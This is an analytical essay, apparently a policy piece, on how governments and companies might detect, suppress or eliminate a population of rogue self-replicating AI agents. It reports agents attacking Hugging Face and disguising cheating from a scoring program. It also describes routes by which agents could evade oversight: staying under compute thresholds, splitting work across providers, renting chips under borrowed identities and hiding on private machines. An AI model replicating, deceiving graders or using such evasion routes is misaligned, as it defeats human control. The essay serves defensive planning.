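The most important difference between human groups and rogue AI is probably how quickly they can replace lost members. A drug gang may need a year to find and train a chemist, but a new copy of an AI agent has the same skills as the original as soon as it starts running.

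The dependence on hardware partly makes up for this. Suppose a model's weights take up 5 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least 63 of these chips. Smaller models can run on a single gaming card but are usually less capable.

Killing members of an armed group can strengthen it by giving it grieving relatives to recruit. Deleting a copy of a rogue AI leaves no such relatives, but criminals who profit from rogue agents, among others, might still shelter them.

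Weaknesses shared by copies of a rogue AI could help defenders a great deal or not at all. Suppose a detection method has a 90 percent chance of finding any given copy. If 100 copies hide in different ways, the method will miss about ten, and the chance of finding every one is about 1 in 38,000. If all 100 hide in exactly the same way, there is a 90 percent chance of finding them all and a 10 percent chance of finding none. Identical copies therefore make elimination much more likely but steady suppression less predictable. The copies may not stay identical for long, since they would accumulate different tools and memories, and defenders would keep removing the ones that were easiest to find.

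### What defenders could see

Police learn much of what they know about a gang from informers, rivals and captured members. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, point out that a rogue agent has no associates to question, but it leaves technical traces. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source intelligence, and identified 12 kinds of trace. They consider traffic to the companies that host AI models the most reliable thing to monitor, because a few cloud providers run most of the world's advanced AI.

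Bollinger and colleagues think outsiders would have little chance of noticing an agent copying itself between servers, but a regulator with access to companies' data would have a good chance. An agent running entirely on privately owned machines leaves fewer traces for anyone to find. These are expert judgements, since there was no confirmed escape to test them against.

Some of the necessary records already exist. The four AI vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined log how much text a model processes for every request. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cloud companies' billing records as usable for monitoring now, and adds that large data centres can be detected by their electricity use and heat.

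But much of this monitoring aims to catch companies training very large models, and a rogue population could use far less computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates a customer's computing by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the number of seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, one copy running on 63 H100s would use about 6.5 × 10^22 operations a month. If customers were flagged at 10^26 operations, a common threshold for training the largest models, a single customer could run about 1,500 copies for a month without being flagged.

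A lower threshold would catch smaller populations, but it would also flag any firm running an ordinary chatbot on 63 chips. Even misuse that needs a lot of computing power may not look unusual to a cloud provider, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Agents could also divide their work among several providers, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that providers share information.

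That proposal has providers report twice a year, which may be often enough to enforce export rules. But a population of rogue AIs that doubled every week would double 26 times between reports, enough in principle to turn one copy into 67 million. Nobody could count the copies missing from the records, so the visible population might stay stable while the total grew.

### Monitoring chips and customers

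To close these gaps, governments would need to know who rents computing power and eventually who owns it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers link all computing to verified identities and refuse large amounts of it to unverified customers. The idea comes from banking rules against money laundering. Criminals get around those rules by paying people to lend their names, and an AI agent with money could do the same.

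The United States has begun to regulate remote access to chips for a different reason. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that a rule issued in November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese firms from avoiding export limits by renting chips through the cloud. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The rule shows that a government can extend chip controls to cloud rental, but it would do little to stop an AI agent from renting chips inside the United States under someone else's name.

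Chips could also require permission to run. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that stop working without a valid licence. Authorities could withhold the licence from any chip that rogue agents had taken over. Engineers would have to harden existing versions against attack, and every country with access to such chips would have to cooperate. Chips already in use would keep working without a licence.

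None of this covers ordinary computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts that containment will become much harder once replication works on cheap hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists limiting sales of personal computers and gaming chips as one option, possibly along with mandatory monitoring of some hardware.

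The loss of privacy would increase sharply at that point. A cloud provider can count chip-hours without reading anyone's data, but to find a small model on a rented server, it may have to inspect what the server is doing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* questions whether such inspection would be legal or commercially workable at the required scale. The uses of such a system could also expand, as Section 702's did.

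### If the population doubled every week

If a rogue AI's copies double every week, defenders must destroy half of them every week to keep the population constant. If defenders act less often, they must destroy a much larger share each time.

| Time between strikes | Share to destroy each time | Survivors allowed per 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 5,000 |
| 2 weeks | 75% | 2,500 |
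| 4 weeks | 94% | 625 |
| 8 weeks | 99.6% | 39 |
| 13 weeks | 99.99% | 1 |

Governments would struggle to keep up with rogue AI. In four tabletop exercises, the research institute RAND asked participants to play senior American officials during a massive cyberattack. The participants learned only after about a week of game time that rogue AI agents were responsible. A population of agents that doubled weekly would have doubled by then. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or rogue AI.

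Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They also said the United States had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. The exercises can't show how likely a worldwide spread is, because the scenario began with one. They are better evidence of how slowly a government might decide.

Companies can react faster. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has required staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. OpenAI also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company can only pause agents that run on its own computers, and nobody can pause an agent that the monitoring misses. When Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks, the system missed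 20 of them in every run and caught only eight in every run.

Weekly doubling is hypothetical, and a population of large models couldn't sustain it for long without attracting attention. After ten weeks, one copy would have become 1,024, which together would need about 65,000 H100s. Agents that covered their own costs would probably grow more slowly. At the 20 percent a month in the earlier example, the population would double about every 3.8 months, and ordinary police work might keep up with that.

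But agents may find ways to cut their costs. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent published an iPhone app for about $1,000. Partway through, without being told to, it reorganised its work and cut its running costs to a tenth. If a population that earned $900 for every $1,000 it spent cut its costs to a tenth without earning less, it could grow ninefold a month instead of shrinking. One app project is weak evidence that agents can generally do this, but defenders shouldn't assume that an unprofitable population will stay unprofitable.

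### The worst attack and the long run

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also warned in September 2026 that a network of AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage, according to the Associated Press. Society could absorb that, since cybercrime already costs trillions a year by Sourbut's estimate. Society also recovered from a faulty 2024 software update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. But Amodei expects the possible damage to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

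*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the extreme case of an AI that threatens humanity. Such an AI might have deep access to important systems and survive without people to maintain its hardware. No AI system can maintain its own hardware today, so this worst case is still conjecture.

A population small enough to tolerate could also become dangerous because each copy improves. Rogue agents might download newer open models, as anyone can. The length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If the harm each copy could do grew at the same rate, defenders would have to halve the number of copies every four months to keep total potential harm constant, and a limit of 6,400 copies would fall to 100 within two years. Task length is a crude stand-in for harm, and defences would improve too. Still, a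 government that kept to a fixed limit could be accepting more danger every month.

Endurance is the condition most likely to hold, at least for automated measures. Email companies have filtered spam for decades, through elections and budget crises, and cloud companies could block rogue agents in a similar way. Measures that need repeated political approval are more likely to lapse, and a five-week lapse would let a population of agents that doubles weekly grow 32-fold.

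It is harder to keep countries cooperating against rogue AI than to keep software running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once a population of agents is loose on networks run by many organisations, no party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. Agents could survive wherever a provider or government refused to help, much as hackers work from Russia.

Expensive restrictions would also be hard to keep in place. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a rogue AI from neutralising it, and warns that lifting containment too early would put defenders back where they started. Dormant copies of the AI on consumer devices, for example, might restart when the restrictions end. Defenders could avoid this by keeping networks disconnected indefinitely, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do so unless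 the damage was already close to existential.

### Methods that might transfer

Cutting off accounts looks like the most promising method against agents that rely on hosted models. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a tool that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Police could also use takedowns. The operation against the Emotet botnet is a good precedent because police removed the malware from victims' machines as well as taking over its servers. Takedowns would be much less useful against agents that kept their own weights on many scattered machines, since any surviving copy could start again.

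Giving priority to the most harmful conduct could work even if agents ignored threats. Suppose agents pass their habits on to their copies, and half the agents are harmful. If defenders remove 60 percent of the harmful copies and 20 percent of the harmless ones in each round, and the rest multiply equally fast, only 11 percent will be harmful after three rounds. The agents don't have to understand the policy, whereas Boston's gang members had to understand the warning. But defenders can only favour agents that look harmless, and some of those might be accumulating money or computing power for later. The mechanism is conjecture, although selection has similar effects on human criminals.

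It is more doubtful that offers rewarding restraint would work. Vermeer does not study deterrence or persuasion but considers them likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. There is a little evidence that agents respond to expected consequences. The agents that attacked Hugging Face assumed that a scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, and they disguised the cheating instead of stopping.

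An offer would also have to avoid rewarding replication. If a government promised some computing power in a supervised data centre to each copy that surrendered, a population could get more computing power by making more copies. A single offer to the whole population would avoid this problem, but without a leader, no copy could accept it for the others. Identical copies might all reach the same decision anyway, an advantage that negotiators with cartels don't have.

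### RAND's drastic options

Vermeer's study for RAND examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. One would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. A metal building without windows can reduce the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded targets. The pulses could wreck power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

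Shutting down the internet would be less deadly but hard to achieve. Networks announce which addresses they can reach. If all of the largest ones withdrew those announcements at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of those networks are probably outside the United States. The government could instead target the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the system's records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an agent could use the numerical addresses directly.

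Physically disconnecting the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and the main undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, although some would take other routes. Any of these shutdowns would at best contain the agents, and defenders would then have to search for the copies without using the internet.

The remaining option is to release other AI. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the resources that rogue agents need, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find the agents and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools relatively more likely to work but highly speculative. A tightly controlled hunter might lose to a less restricted opponent, and one with more freedom might itself go rogue. But defenders could give the hunter whole data centres, a large advantage over rogue agents that had to find computing power where they could.

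Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he expects to work better when defenders can identify the target, so the study doesn't show that every technical response would fail. No country could shut down the internet every few weeks, so these measures can't replace easy, routine suppression and are instead for emergencies in which it has already failed.

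### When to suppress and when to eliminate

*How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, compares an escaped AI to an invasive species. In some respects the comparison fits better than war or crime, because a plant or a beetle has no leader to kill and no grievance to settle. Conservationists usually try to wipe out a new arrival while it occupies a small area, and settle for control once it has spread too far. Gruetzemacher describes a similar early period for rogue AI, when an escaped system still depends on computers that defenders can identify. But the comparison understates the later danger, because beetles can't teach one another to avoid traps or upgrade themselves, as AI systems might.

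The strongest argument for suppression is that elimination may be impossible. Once thousands of private machines hold a rogue AI's weights, no authority can prove that it has deleted the last copy. A government that insisted on proof might have to search every computer in the country and persuade every other government to do the same. Suppression could keep the population of rogue agents too small and poor to compete with companies and states that have far more chips. This is roughly how society lives with computer viruses. The argument holds if harm depends on the number of copies, if defenders can see and cut off what the population needs to grow, and if rogue agents don't become more capable than the defences against them.

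The strongest argument against suppression is that one failure could be irreversible. Israel changed its policy after 7 October, but a society that had permanently lost control to AI could not change course. Even a small risk adds up when rounds of suppression are frequent. If each weekly round carried a 0.1 percent chance of irreversible failure, the chance over ten years would be 41 percent. If the risk per round were the same but rounds were three years apart, it would be about 0.3 percent. The risk of irreversible failure is a good reason to attempt elimination while the AI population is still small, or when a handful of copies could do catastrophic harm. It is a weaker reason once defenders can no longer find every copy, because a failed attempt at elimination also leaves survivors.

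Announcing a tolerable level early could therefore do damage by giving officials a reason to stop searching while they could still find every copy. The worst situation would be a population that had already spread widely and in which a few copies could cause a catastrophe. Elimination would no longer be feasible and suppression would be too dangerous, which is why Vermeer considers it imperative to prevent such a crisis.
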